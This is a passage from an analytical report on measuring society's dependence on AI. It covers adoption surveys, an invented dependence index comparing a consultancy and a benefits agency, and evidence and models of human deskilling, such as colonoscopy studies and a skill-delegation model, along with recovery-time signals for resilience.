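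Surveys of workers give higher numbers than surveys of businesses. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. A year earlier the figures were 45, 23 and 10 per cent (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that there was already a gap in late 2025, when about 18 per cent of firms but 41 per cent of individuals had adopted AI. Large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI, and some employees use it even though their employer hasn't adopted it.

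At least 700 million people worldwide were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the number has grown since. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent. These figures include people who ask for a recipe once a week but leave out the benefits agency's claimants, whose income depends on one organisation's AI even if they have never opened a chatbot.

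### Work that people have rebuilt around AI

In most American businesses, AI integration is still shallow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number. In Gallup's May survey, 65 per cent of employees at organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

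AI companies can measure integration more directly from their own records. In its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user gives Claude a task and then little or no further input. Anthropic classed 45 per cent of chat conversations from November 2025 as automated and 52 per cent as augmented, in which the user and Claude worked on the task together.

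Businesses can also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, or API. This matters more for dependence, because a process may then run on AI all day without anyone opening a chat window. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that nearly eight in ten of these business interactions were automated in 2025. By February 2026 the share had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributed to a shift in how workflows are classified. Anthropic (2026) found that coding tasks were still moving from chat to more automated API workflows while the measured share fell.

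Even a stable automation share would be a poor measure of dependence, because it reflects how people delegate tasks to AI, not whether they have alternatives. For example, someone who delegates a translation with one instruction may have three other ways to get it done.

Agents take on longer stretches of work than chatbots do. The median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The study excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Dependence may well be greatest there, since no one is following the work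 closely enough to take it over.

Anthropic is an extreme case of integration. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, counting only interactive use. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Junior positions also made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring.

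Other companies describe a milder version of the same change. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A company can quickly cancel its subscription, but if it stopped hiring for a role years ago, it has nobody to give the work back to, even if the remaining staff have kept their skills.

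### What financial regulators ask

Financial regulators have worried about outside suppliers for longer than most, because a bank may be unable to serve its customers when its technology supplier has an outage. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, sets out what those authorities should find out about AI suppliers.

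To measure dependence on AI, authorities should first identify which AI services are critical, meaning that their loss could significantly impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. They should then look at how many firms rely on the same few suppliers, how easily firms could replace those suppliers, and how far a failure would spread through the financial system.

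For substitutability, the board suggests four indicators:

- the relative cost and performance of widely used AI services
- the cost of switching between services and the time it takes
- the number of competitive suppliers
- the number of firms whose AI, cloud computing and hardware come as a single package.

Cost and performance are the easiest to find because public leaderboards list them, but they only show that a good alternative exists. Time to switch measures dependence more directly, and it can lengthen even as more suppliers enter the market. An agent that a bank has connected to its email, databases and payment systems takes longer to replace than a chatbot of equal ability.

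The board found little evidence that authorities assess in depth how easily AI services could be replaced. Fewer than half of those it surveyed collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Only a few assessed how critical AI services are, and they tended to rely on firms' own judgement. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that third parties had implemented 33 per cent of financial firms' AI uses, nearly double the 17 per cent of two years earlier, but the firms rated only about 16 per cent of the third-party uses as highly material.

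Two newer regimes should produce better data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, firms grade how hard the supplier would be to replace and record whether they have an exit plan. Supervisors can designate a supplier as critical, based partly on how hard it would be to replace, and oversee it directly. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then require that supplier to test its resilience and report serious incidents.

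Both regimes focus on suppliers, so they would largely miss a model that a bank downloads and runs on its own computers. They are also designed mainly to keep a service running, if necessary with another supplier. A firm could therefore have an excellent plan for switching AI models without having any plan for working without AI.

### An index for two organisations

A rough index can multiply these quantities together, because an organisation isn't dependent if it uses AI for nothing critical, loses nothing without it or can replace it at once. Banks similarly estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share they would lose and the amount owed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts this to AI agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far the harm spreads.

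For dependence, let

D = s × l × t

- s is the share of critical tasks that use AI. This is delegation, counted over critical tasks only.
- l is the share of output lost on those tasks while the AI is missing.
- t is the number of days it takes to replace the AI.

D is then the number of days' worth of critical output the organisation loses, if the daily loss stays constant until the replacement arrives. The value of t depends on what the replacement is, so the table gives separate results for losing a supplier and losing all AI. All the inputs are invented.

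| | Consultancy | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI | 90% | 5% |
| Critical tasks that use AI (s) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Output lost on those tasks (l) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Days to change AI supplier | 2 | 30 |
| Days to replace AI with people | 60 | 120 |
| D if the supplier fails | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| D if no AI is available | 3.6 | 28.8 |

The agency is 60 times as dependent as the consultancy on its current supplier and 8 times as dependent on AI in general. The comparison for AI in general is less secure, because the two organisations would tie at 3.6 days if all three of the agency's estimates were double their true values. But it matters more for a point of no return, since governments might need to withdraw a whole class of AI systems.

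One weakness of the index is that it gives the same score to a total loss for one day and a 1 per cent loss for a hundred days, though a hospital could easily absorb the second but not the first. UK banks already have to set the longest disruption each important service could tolerate, and comparing t with such a limit would distinguish the two cases.

Multiplying averages can understate the loss when the tasks that lose the most output also lose it for the longest. Suppose that half of an organisation's AI-supported tasks would lose 90 per cent of their output for 100 days, and the other half would lose 10 per cent for 2 days. The average loss is 45.1 days of output per task, but multiplying the average percentage loss by the average duration gives only 25.5. Tasks can also depend on one another. If nobody at the benefits agency can assess claims, the staff who make the payments have nothing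 to pay, and the damage spreads well beyond the 30 per cent of tasks that use AI.

Adding up each organisation's dependence on AI would also understate how much a society depends on it. Suppose ten such agencies lost their AI at once, and there were only enough trainers to rebuild one agency at a time. The first would recover after 120 days and the last after 1,200. Each agency could truthfully tell a regulator that replacement takes four months, but that estimate assumes no other agency needs the trainers, and nine of the ten would take longer.

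### Driver, state or both

Adoption responds to capability, price and what other people do, so it could be a state variable with capability as its driver. Integration changes more slowly, because it involves contracts, job descriptions and office closures, so it works better as a driver of faster quantities, such as how carefully staff check AI output. Dependence as a whole can be a state variable or a driver, but not both in the same equation. The combined index should probably be neither, because its three factors change at different speeds and a steady value could hide a falling s and a rising t.

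A state variable has to recover after a shock. When an outage ends, people generally go back to using AI, so if anything, the high level of use recovers. To warn of a jump into dependence, use would have to fall back after each burst caused by a new model, as people returned to their older ways of working, and take longer to do so each time. Gallup's figures show use only climbing, with no sign of a balance point at either a low or a high level.

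Dependence could still be very hard to reverse without any fold. Suppose the agency's AI deteriorated until using it lost 5 days' output a year compared with doing the work by hand. Going back to people would lose 28.8 days' output straight away, which would take nearly six years to make up. A manager with a three-year budget would keep an AI system that nobody would now choose to install. This is a form of hysteresis, but it comes from the output lost in switching. The system need not recover more slowly from disturbances beforehand, so early-warning statistics would miss it.

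### Electricity and banking

One could reply that societies already depend completely on other systems. A modern city would be in serious trouble after a few days without electricity, and a week without payments would be nearly as bad. Yet few people think that humanity has lost control to the power grid. If dependence alone were dangerous, we should already have seen evidence of it.

The reply is right that dependence can be safe, and these cases show that it is safer when a lost service can be replaced or restored quickly. Electricity from one power station is the same as electricity from another, so operators can replace a failed plant's output within minutes from reserves they keep running. Hospitals have their own generators, and grid operators plan how to restart a dead network. When a blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal around midday on 28 April 2025, operators restored nearly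 all supply by the next morning. In the index, electricity's s and l are close to 1 for much of the economy, but its t is less than a day.

Banking is less reassuring. Deposit insurance protects ordinary customers, and authorities can often close a failed bank on a Friday and have another bank open its branches on Monday. This works when one bank fails at a time, but in 2008 many banks got into trouble together, and recovery took years and a great deal of public money. Many protections also came after disasters. The United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. Societies learned to depend on banks safely by surviving such failures, which may not be possible with AI.

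Some of this applies to AI. Businesses can keep a second supplier and run downloadable models on their own machines. But emergency plans for electricity are meant to restore it, whereas correcting a dangerous AI system may mean keeping it off. A closer comparison is Japan's withdrawal from nuclear power. Reactors supplied nearly 30 per cent of the country's electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 all of them were shut down. Power companies burned more imported gas and oil in existing plants, and households and factories used less electricity. This was expensive, but Japan mostly avoided blackouts.

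Japan could do this because it still had the other plants. The AI equivalent would be to withdraw one family of models while other models, or people, took over the work. If the remaining models shared the same flaw, only people could take over, and t would be the time needed to hire and train them. Officials in a country that depends on electricity can still judge for themselves whether to close a power station, but officials who rely on AI for analysis and advice might have to use a system's help to decide whether to withdraw that same system.

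### Dependence against the five tests

Adoption is the best-measured aspect of society's dependence on AI, with regular surveys of large samples, but it matters least. Integration is measured from company records whose categories keep changing, and substitutability is hardly measured at all. Even the census survey produces only 26 national readings a year, so collecting five hundred would take about 19 years. The survey could also ask businesses how long they would need to restore normal output if AI were unavailable. Had the winter survey included this question, it would have produced up to 117,000 estimates of that recovery time, t. Many would be guesses, but they could be checked during outages.

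Dependence works reasonably well as a slow driver. Daily use of AI at work rose from 10 to 16 per cent in a year, a doubling time of about 18 months. The length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. The ratio of response time to driver timescale is about 0.06 for a habit that settles within a month and about 0.2 for the benefits agency, which needs four months to replace its AI with people. Dependence is probably changing much faster at companies like Anthropic than these national figures suggest.

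Society's dependence on AI does not yet qualify as a state variable, because nobody has shown that it returns to a lower level after a surge. A self-reinforcing loop is plausible, since organisations that rely on AI stop paying for alternatives and then rely on it more. But switching costs would cause much of the same persistence without a second stable state, and existing data can't separate the two explanations.

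Dependence does best on the last test, because difficulty doing without AI directly weakens people's ability to correct it. How much depends on who is acting. The agency's manager can't absorb the loss of 28.8 days of output, but a government could pay for temporary staff and accept the delays, even for a few dozen agencies. If most of the public sector had rebuilt its work in the same way, the government would run out of trained people to hire while it still had plenty of money.

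## Whether people can still do the work without AI

Fallback competence is how well people can do a task without the AI they normally use. It limits any correction that involves switching AI off, because even a government with money for temporary staff has to find people who can do the job. It also affects whether anyone notices that AI needs correcting, since people who can't do a task themselves will struggle to recognise when AI has done it badly.

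People may lack a skill because they have lost it or because they never acquired it. A doctor who read scans for twenty years before AI arrived may become rusty but could probably recover with practice, while one who trained with AI from the start may have little skill to recover. An organisation can also lose its ability to work without AI even if no one forgets anything. If a tenth of its staff leave each year and their replacements never learn to work without AI, fewer than half of the staff will know how to after seven years.

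Existing data cover little of this second route. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use show how people apply skills they already have, but reveal much less about whether newcomers are developing skills. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the screen, and the clinics switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found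 at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

The fall was statistically significant, even after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group, and the clinics' workload had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may miss more when they are hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each examination took. Most of the decline came from the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, where the combined rate fell from 34.6 to 24.6 per cent. The rate at the other two fell from 22.3 to 19.7 per cent. Some of the decline may be regression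 to the mean, the tendency of unusually high readings to be followed by more ordinary ones.

With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This is puzzling too, because they had found more without any AI a few months earlier, and a trial of the same device had shown a relative gain of about 20 per cent. Busier clinics or different patients would explain a fall both with and without AI. A loss of skill might also explain it, because the doctor still has to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall when AI is on.

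Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The study measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
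|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not a true rate of about 23 per cent. They also gained nothing from AI while they had it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it had little chance to erode their skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result for that group is weak.

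Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore reflect a temporary habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. If so, fallback competence recovers after a disturbance, as a state variable should, though nobody has measured how fast.

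There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopies for three years and found that detection without AI did not decline, which a commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called reassuring. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

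Airlines have worried about this for longer, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued two safety alerts recommending more manual flying. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites *Thoughts in flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014) for the finding that 38 per cent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots, while their physical control of the aircraft held up well. That figure needs checking against the original, which, judging by its title, is about what pilots think about while using automation rather than skill lost over a career.

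### Students and programmers who skip the learning

The evidence about people who never acquire a skill comes from stronger experiments, though most were short. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI can harm learning*, gave high-school students help from GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students at a large school in Turkey took part, in about fifty classes over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had an ordinary chat interface, another had a tutor version designed with teachers' input to give hints, and a third had only textbooks and notes.

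Students who used the ordinary version scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group on practice problems, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without AI. Those who used the tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same as the textbook group on the exam. Good practice scores therefore did not show what students could do without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Half could ask GPT-4o for help during two tasks lasting up to 35 minutes, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and explaining errors), the skill people most need to check AI's code. The programmers without AI met a median of three errors during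 the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out each one themselves.

Scores varied widely with how people used AI. Four people who handed all the coding to AI scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts scored 65 per cent, and two who had AI write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the figures are only suggestive. The last approach looks almost the same as full delegation until the follow-up questions begin, so a company that logged only how much code AI wrote could not tell the two apart.

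When people do worse after losing access to AI, a drop in effort can look like a loss of skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people an AI assistant for about a dozen fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems and the control group 74 per cent. However, that experiment excluded people who did badly in practice, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment, which tested the ability of its 585 participants beforehand, found a smaller gap, with 71 per cent for the AI group and 77 per cent for the control group.

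People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had missed some practice, and those who used AI mainly to get answers also skipped 13 per cent of the final problems, compared with 7 per cent in the control group. A poor result on a day without AI could therefore mean that people can't do the work, or that they see no reason to try.

Over longer periods, the effect seems to depend on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users whose signs of AI use were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI, the difference was smaller and not significant. The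 effects are modest, and careful preparation could produce the same signs as AI use.

Yao also describes a three-month trial that Autor and colleagues ran with patent lawyers. When the lawyers later worked without AI, only the senior ones did better than a control group. Junior lawyers did about as well as the control group on average, but more of them did either well or badly. An organisation that tracked only the average would see no change even if some of its junior staff had stopped learning.

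### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park and colleagues turn these concerns into a model with two quantities that affect each other. H is human skill and D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. K is AI capability relative to a human expert, so AI with K = 0.9 is 90 per cent as good. If everyone in the group behaves alike, the equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

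dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

The first term in the skill equation is learning. People learn only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D, and they learn fastest when they have some skill to build on and some room to improve. The small number ε lets complete beginners learn, though slowly. The second term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. In the delegation equation, people hand over more work when AI is better than they are, and δ measures how strongly they copy one another. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

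The two equations form a loop in which delegation reduces skill, lower skill makes AI look better by comparison, and people then delegate more. For any K below 1, the model has two stable states: an autonomous state, where people have full skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), and a dependent state, where they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). An unstable equilibrium lies between them, with a dividing line running through it. The state a group ends up in depends on which side of the line it starts on.

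### Delegation slows down before skill does

Suppose a group is in the autonomous state and something briefly pushes its delegation up, such as a free trial of a new AI product. While D is small and H is close to 1, the delegation equation reduces to

dD/dt ≈ −γ(1 − K)D

Delegation therefore falls back at a rate of γ(1 − K), which approaches zero as AI approaches human level. If the shock reduces only skill, for instance because several experts leave, skill recovers at a rate of α(1 + ε), which does not depend on K. With the model's standard values (α = 0.05, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 per time step), the recovery times are as follows.

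| K | Recovery time of delegation | Recovery time of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.90 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.99 | 200 steps | 20 steps |

Delegation takes ten times as long to recover at K = 0.99 as at K = 0.90. The group also becomes easier to tip as K rises. With skill at its maximum and γ equal to δ, as here, delegation starts to reinforce itself once it exceeds 1 − K, which is 10 per cent of tasks at K = 0.90 and 1 per cent at K = 0.99. At K = 1 the autonomous state becomes unstable, and the group moves to the dependent state.

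In this model, delegation is a better variable to watch than skill. A rise in delegation keeps skill lower for as long as it lasts, so a record of skill would also show some slowing. But ordinary shocks to skill, which recover at the usual speed, would obscure it. Delegation is also easier to measure, because an organisation can count it from software logs without taking AI away from anyone.

This warning, however, applies only where people delegate almost nothing. The model has no stable state in which people use AI for some of their work and keep their skills, but a third of American employees already use AI at work at least a few times a week. Their workplaces are either moving toward full dependence or kept from it by something the equations leave out, such as tasks AI can't do or rules that require people to do certain tasks. If these workplaces do have a stable state, its recovery rate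 might not follow 1 − K.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues emphasise a threshold well below K = 1. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation and occasional AI failures, and repeated this 50 times at each level of AI capability. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They call K ≈ 0.85 the critical threshold because skill fell most steeply near there.

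The autonomous state still exists at that point, and they attribute the early collapse to noise that pushes people across the dividing line. But the starting point matters at least as much. The simulated people start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1. With the standard values (including β = 0.03 and δ = 0.5), the unstable point at K = 0.85 is at a skill of 0.94 and delegation of 0.09. The group therefore starts with less skill and more delegation than at the unstable point, on the side of the dividing line that leads to collapse. In the first step, its delegation rises by about 0.007 while its skill rises by only 0.005, and delegation soon grows out of control.

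Solving the two equations without noise shows that a group with this start becomes dependent whenever K is above about 0.75. The simulations also limit AI to 70 per cent of tasks, which makes collapse harder, so the two thresholds need not match. Consistent with this, a second analysis in the same paper shows that a group starting at 0.95 for skill and 0.02 for delegation stays autonomous at every K below 1.

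The 0.85 threshold therefore depends on the group as well as on AI capability. It applies to a group that is already fairly dependent on AI and somewhat short of full skill. A less skilled group might collapse at a lower level of AI capability, while a more skilled one could live safely with better AI. Regulators who took 0.85 as a general safety limit would be misreading the model, even if all its equations were correct.

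### Days without AI, planned or not

Park and colleagues also tested a rule that people must do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. The results at K = 0.9 are

| Tasks done without AI under the rule | Final skill (H) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

They recommend the 20 per cent rule, equivalent to one AI-free day a week, because it preserves 92 per cent more skill than having no rule. But so little skill remains without a rule that a group starting at 0.8 still loses most of its skill under the 20 per cent rule. Only the 40 per cent rule keeps the group above 0.5, the level they use to mark resilience.

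AI failures have a similar effect, because they force people to practise. At K = 0.9, final skill is 0.127 with perfectly reliable AI and 0.346 when AI is unavailable a quarter of the time. The difference quantifies Bainbridge's irony of automation. Unreliable AI is still undesirable, because a failure does the most damage when few people can take over. A planned day without AI gives the same practice at a time when supervisors and extra staff are available.

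The model counts every task done without AI as useful practice. The fraction experiments suggest that some people would skip the hard parts or wait for AI to come back, so a rule that only bans AI might achieve less than the simulations imply. Practice could also achieve more if organisations chose the tasks well, because people don't need to spend a fifth of their week practising work they could relearn in an afternoon.

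### Relearning is slow, but perhaps not centuries

Park and colleagues claim that dependence on AI is practically irreversible. They estimate that people who start with no skill would need about 2,000 steps without AI to reach a skill of 0.5, and write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries to recover.

Their estimate appears to assume that learning continues at its initial crawl. In their equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. With D = 0, the time needed to climb from zero to 0.5 is

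ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

which comes to about 92 steps. That is close to the 78 steps the paper gives in a separate analysis of recovery. For comparison, skill halves in about 23 steps under full delegation. Relearning from nothing is slow, but it isn't close to impossible.

How long this would take in practice depends on the length of a step, which the paper does not specify. If one step is a week and a half, the simulated rate of forgetting matches the rate fitted to the Polish colonoscopy data, and 92 steps take about two and a half years. In a field where people both forget and learn much more slowly, the same 92 steps could take decades.

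The harder part is stopping delegation for two and a half years. In the dependent state people are worse than AI at everything, so anyone free to choose goes back to using it. A hospital that needs results this month could not keep AI switched off for that long. A government might manage it by paying for a parallel training programme, if it could still find people who know enough to teach.

### One data point for each curve

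Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of two stable states or a threshold. Even the rates are doubtful, because they fitted the model to four fields using a single measured decline in each. In colonoscopy, a 21 per cent relative decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 a week. Adjusting one number can always reproduce one measurement, so the matches don't test the model.

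Some of the measurements also capture something other than forgetting. The students who used GPT-4 did worse than others on material they had just encountered, so they had probably never learned it. For pilots, the model treats a 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill, but a small decline in every pilot's skill could produce the same failure rate if the pass mark were just below their usual level.

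A larger test uses 102 mathematics results from 15 countries in PISA, the OECD's international school tests, from 2003 to 2022. With internet use as a proxy for delegation, the skill equation fits the scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. However, pandemic closures, new curricula and changes in the student population also affect scores. The OECD average fell by 28 points over the period, including 17 points between 2018 and 2022. The test also treats delegation as an input, so it leaves out the second equation and the feedback loop that creates two stable states.

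The measure of K is also a problem. Park and colleagues divide AI's scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores and cap the result at 1. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. Newer models must be at or near the cap, where the equations no longer have an autonomous state. Yet the colonoscopy trials and contest records show small losses or none, rather than a collapse. Either collapse takes longer than a few years, or good exam scores overstate how well AI can replace people at work.

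The evidence would favor the model over a simple gradual decline if skill dropped sharply at some level of AI capability and stayed low after AI was withdrawn. The Norwegian trial is a weak test of whether skill stays low, because its doctors never lost measurable skill. A better test would follow people who had delegated heavily to AI for years.

### Moving up to harder work

Many economists would say that losing some skills is a normal result of better tools. People stopped doing long division by hand and used the time for something more valuable. Some evidence suggests that AI allows this too. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. Forty-five per cent of the answers described familiar work done faster, 37 per cent described work that had been out of reach, and 12 per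 cent described new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents. However, a survey about what AI makes possible tends to draw positive answers, and being able to do something with AI doesn't show that a person could do it alone.

Chess is a better example because players compete without the machine. Yao reports that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But the computer replaced a human opponent, and players still did their own thinking. An AI that writes the finished program does the work that a programmer would have learned from.

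Park and colleagues answer the economists' argument by adding a second skill to their model. If AI takes over the first skill and people put all the time they save into the second, their average skill ends up slightly higher than before. Once AI is good at both, both skills collapse no matter how people divide their time. Moving to harder work therefore helps only while AI is much better at the old work than at the new work.

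That answer depends on the list of skills staying fixed. People may keep finding new things to do, as the developers who direct agents have done, and nothing in the model excludes this. Average skill is also the wrong measure of whether people can work without AI, because it includes skill at directing AI agents, which helps people correct AI that is still running but is useless when no AI is available. Average skill could therefore rise even as people lost the skill they would need if AI were withdrawn.

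Higher-level work may also depend on lower-level skills. People who review AI's code have to recognise its errors, and the programmers who learned with AI did worst at that. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. Researchers at an AI developer are the people who would have to find a flaw in the next model's training.

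### A measurement that is also practice

Fallback competence bears more directly on a point of no return than most candidates do, but it is hard to measure often. The only sure way to measure it is to observe how well people work without AI. The Polish clinics made this possible as part of normal work by switching their AI on and off by date. Together they performed about 216 unassisted colonoscopies a month, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 3 percentage points. A lasting fall of 6 points would be detectable within a few months. Slower recovery would be much harder to detect, because most month-to-month variation would be sampling error and fifty monthly readings take over four years.

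Skill also changes slowly compared with AI. At the forgetting rate fitted to colonoscopy, people lose most of a skill after about 50 weeks without practice. The length of tasks AI can complete doubles in a little over a third of that time. A falling test score would often show the effect of a delegation decision that an organisation had made a year earlier. Frequent records of delegation would give earlier notice, and occasional tests would show whether people who delegate are still learning.

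Newcomers and veterans need separate results, since newcomers may never have acquired the skills that veterans are slowly losing. The tests would also give people practice working without AI, which would change the skills being measured. That would make it harder for scientists to estimate the natural rate of decline, but it gives hospitals a reason to test more often.

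## Recovery time after outages, withdrawals and rollbacks

Most evidence on fallback skill comes from planned trials, but outages also take AI away from people, and they happen often. Each outage is a natural disturbance, so timing the recovery is the most direct way to measure resilience.

Recovery from an outage or a faulty model can be measured in three ways. Service recovery is the time until the AI works again. Output recovery is the time until its users produce as much as before. Rollback time is how long a developer needs to replace a faulty model with an earlier, safe one. AI companies publish plenty of data on service recovery, researchers have some data on output recovery, and only a few rollbacks are public.

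### Small shocks in models and in living cells

In 2007, Van Nes and Scheffer argued for measuring how quickly a system recovers from a small disturbance. In six ecological models, recovery slowed well before the threshold, and its speed was a good indicator of how large a shock the system could survive. This is useful because a small disturbance does little harm, whereas finding the largest survivable shock by trial could destroy the system.

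Veraart and colleagues tested the idea on living cells in 2012. They grew cyanobacteria in light strong enough to damage them. A dense population survives because the cells shade one another, but the light kills a population that becomes too thin. They moved the population towards this threshold, removed a few cells at intervals and timed the regrowth. As the population neared the threshold, regrowth slowed and the autocorrelation of ordinary fluctuations rose. They thought that such measurements could rank systems from robust to fragile, but that chance events made it impossible to predict when a collapse would come.

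Recovery times are a fair way to track resilience only if the shocks are small, or at least equal in size. In the equation dx/dt = m − x² with m = 1, the threshold below which x does not recover is 2 units below the stable point. After a tiny drop, x regains half of the loss in 0.35 units of time. After a drop of 1.5, regaining half takes 0.80, because the pull back towards the stable point is weak near the threshold. A series of ever larger outages could therefore show slower recovery even if resilience had not changed.

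### Drones with damaged propellers

In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025, since published in PNAS), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues looked for the same slowing in machines. They cut pieces off the propellers of two four-rotor drones, one propeller at a time. A drone's controller constantly compares the drone's actual motion with its intended motion and adjusts the rotors to correct any difference.

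The first drone flew itself and consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage. The study used 247 of its flights, at 0, 10 and 15 per cent damage. Van Beers and colleagues inferred slower recovery from the lag-one autocorrelation of the rotor speeds, rather than pushing the drone and timing its return. They calculated the autocorrelation over windows of 0.6 seconds, or 300 readings. The method needed a record of how the drone flew when undamaged, but no model of the drone.

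Autocorrelation rose with damage. When one damaged and one undamaged flight are picked at random, the damaged one has the higher autocorrelation 59 per cent of the time at 10 per cent damage and 76 per cent of the time at 15 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent. The signal was therefore weak a third of the way to the threshold and fairly strong halfway there, but at that point the drone was already occasionally losing control in demanding flights.

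The second drone had a human pilot and simpler control software that relied less on the sensors most disturbed by vibration. Its autocorrelation also rose over 120 flights. It could still hover at 55 per cent damage, so the threshold depended on the controller as well as the damage.

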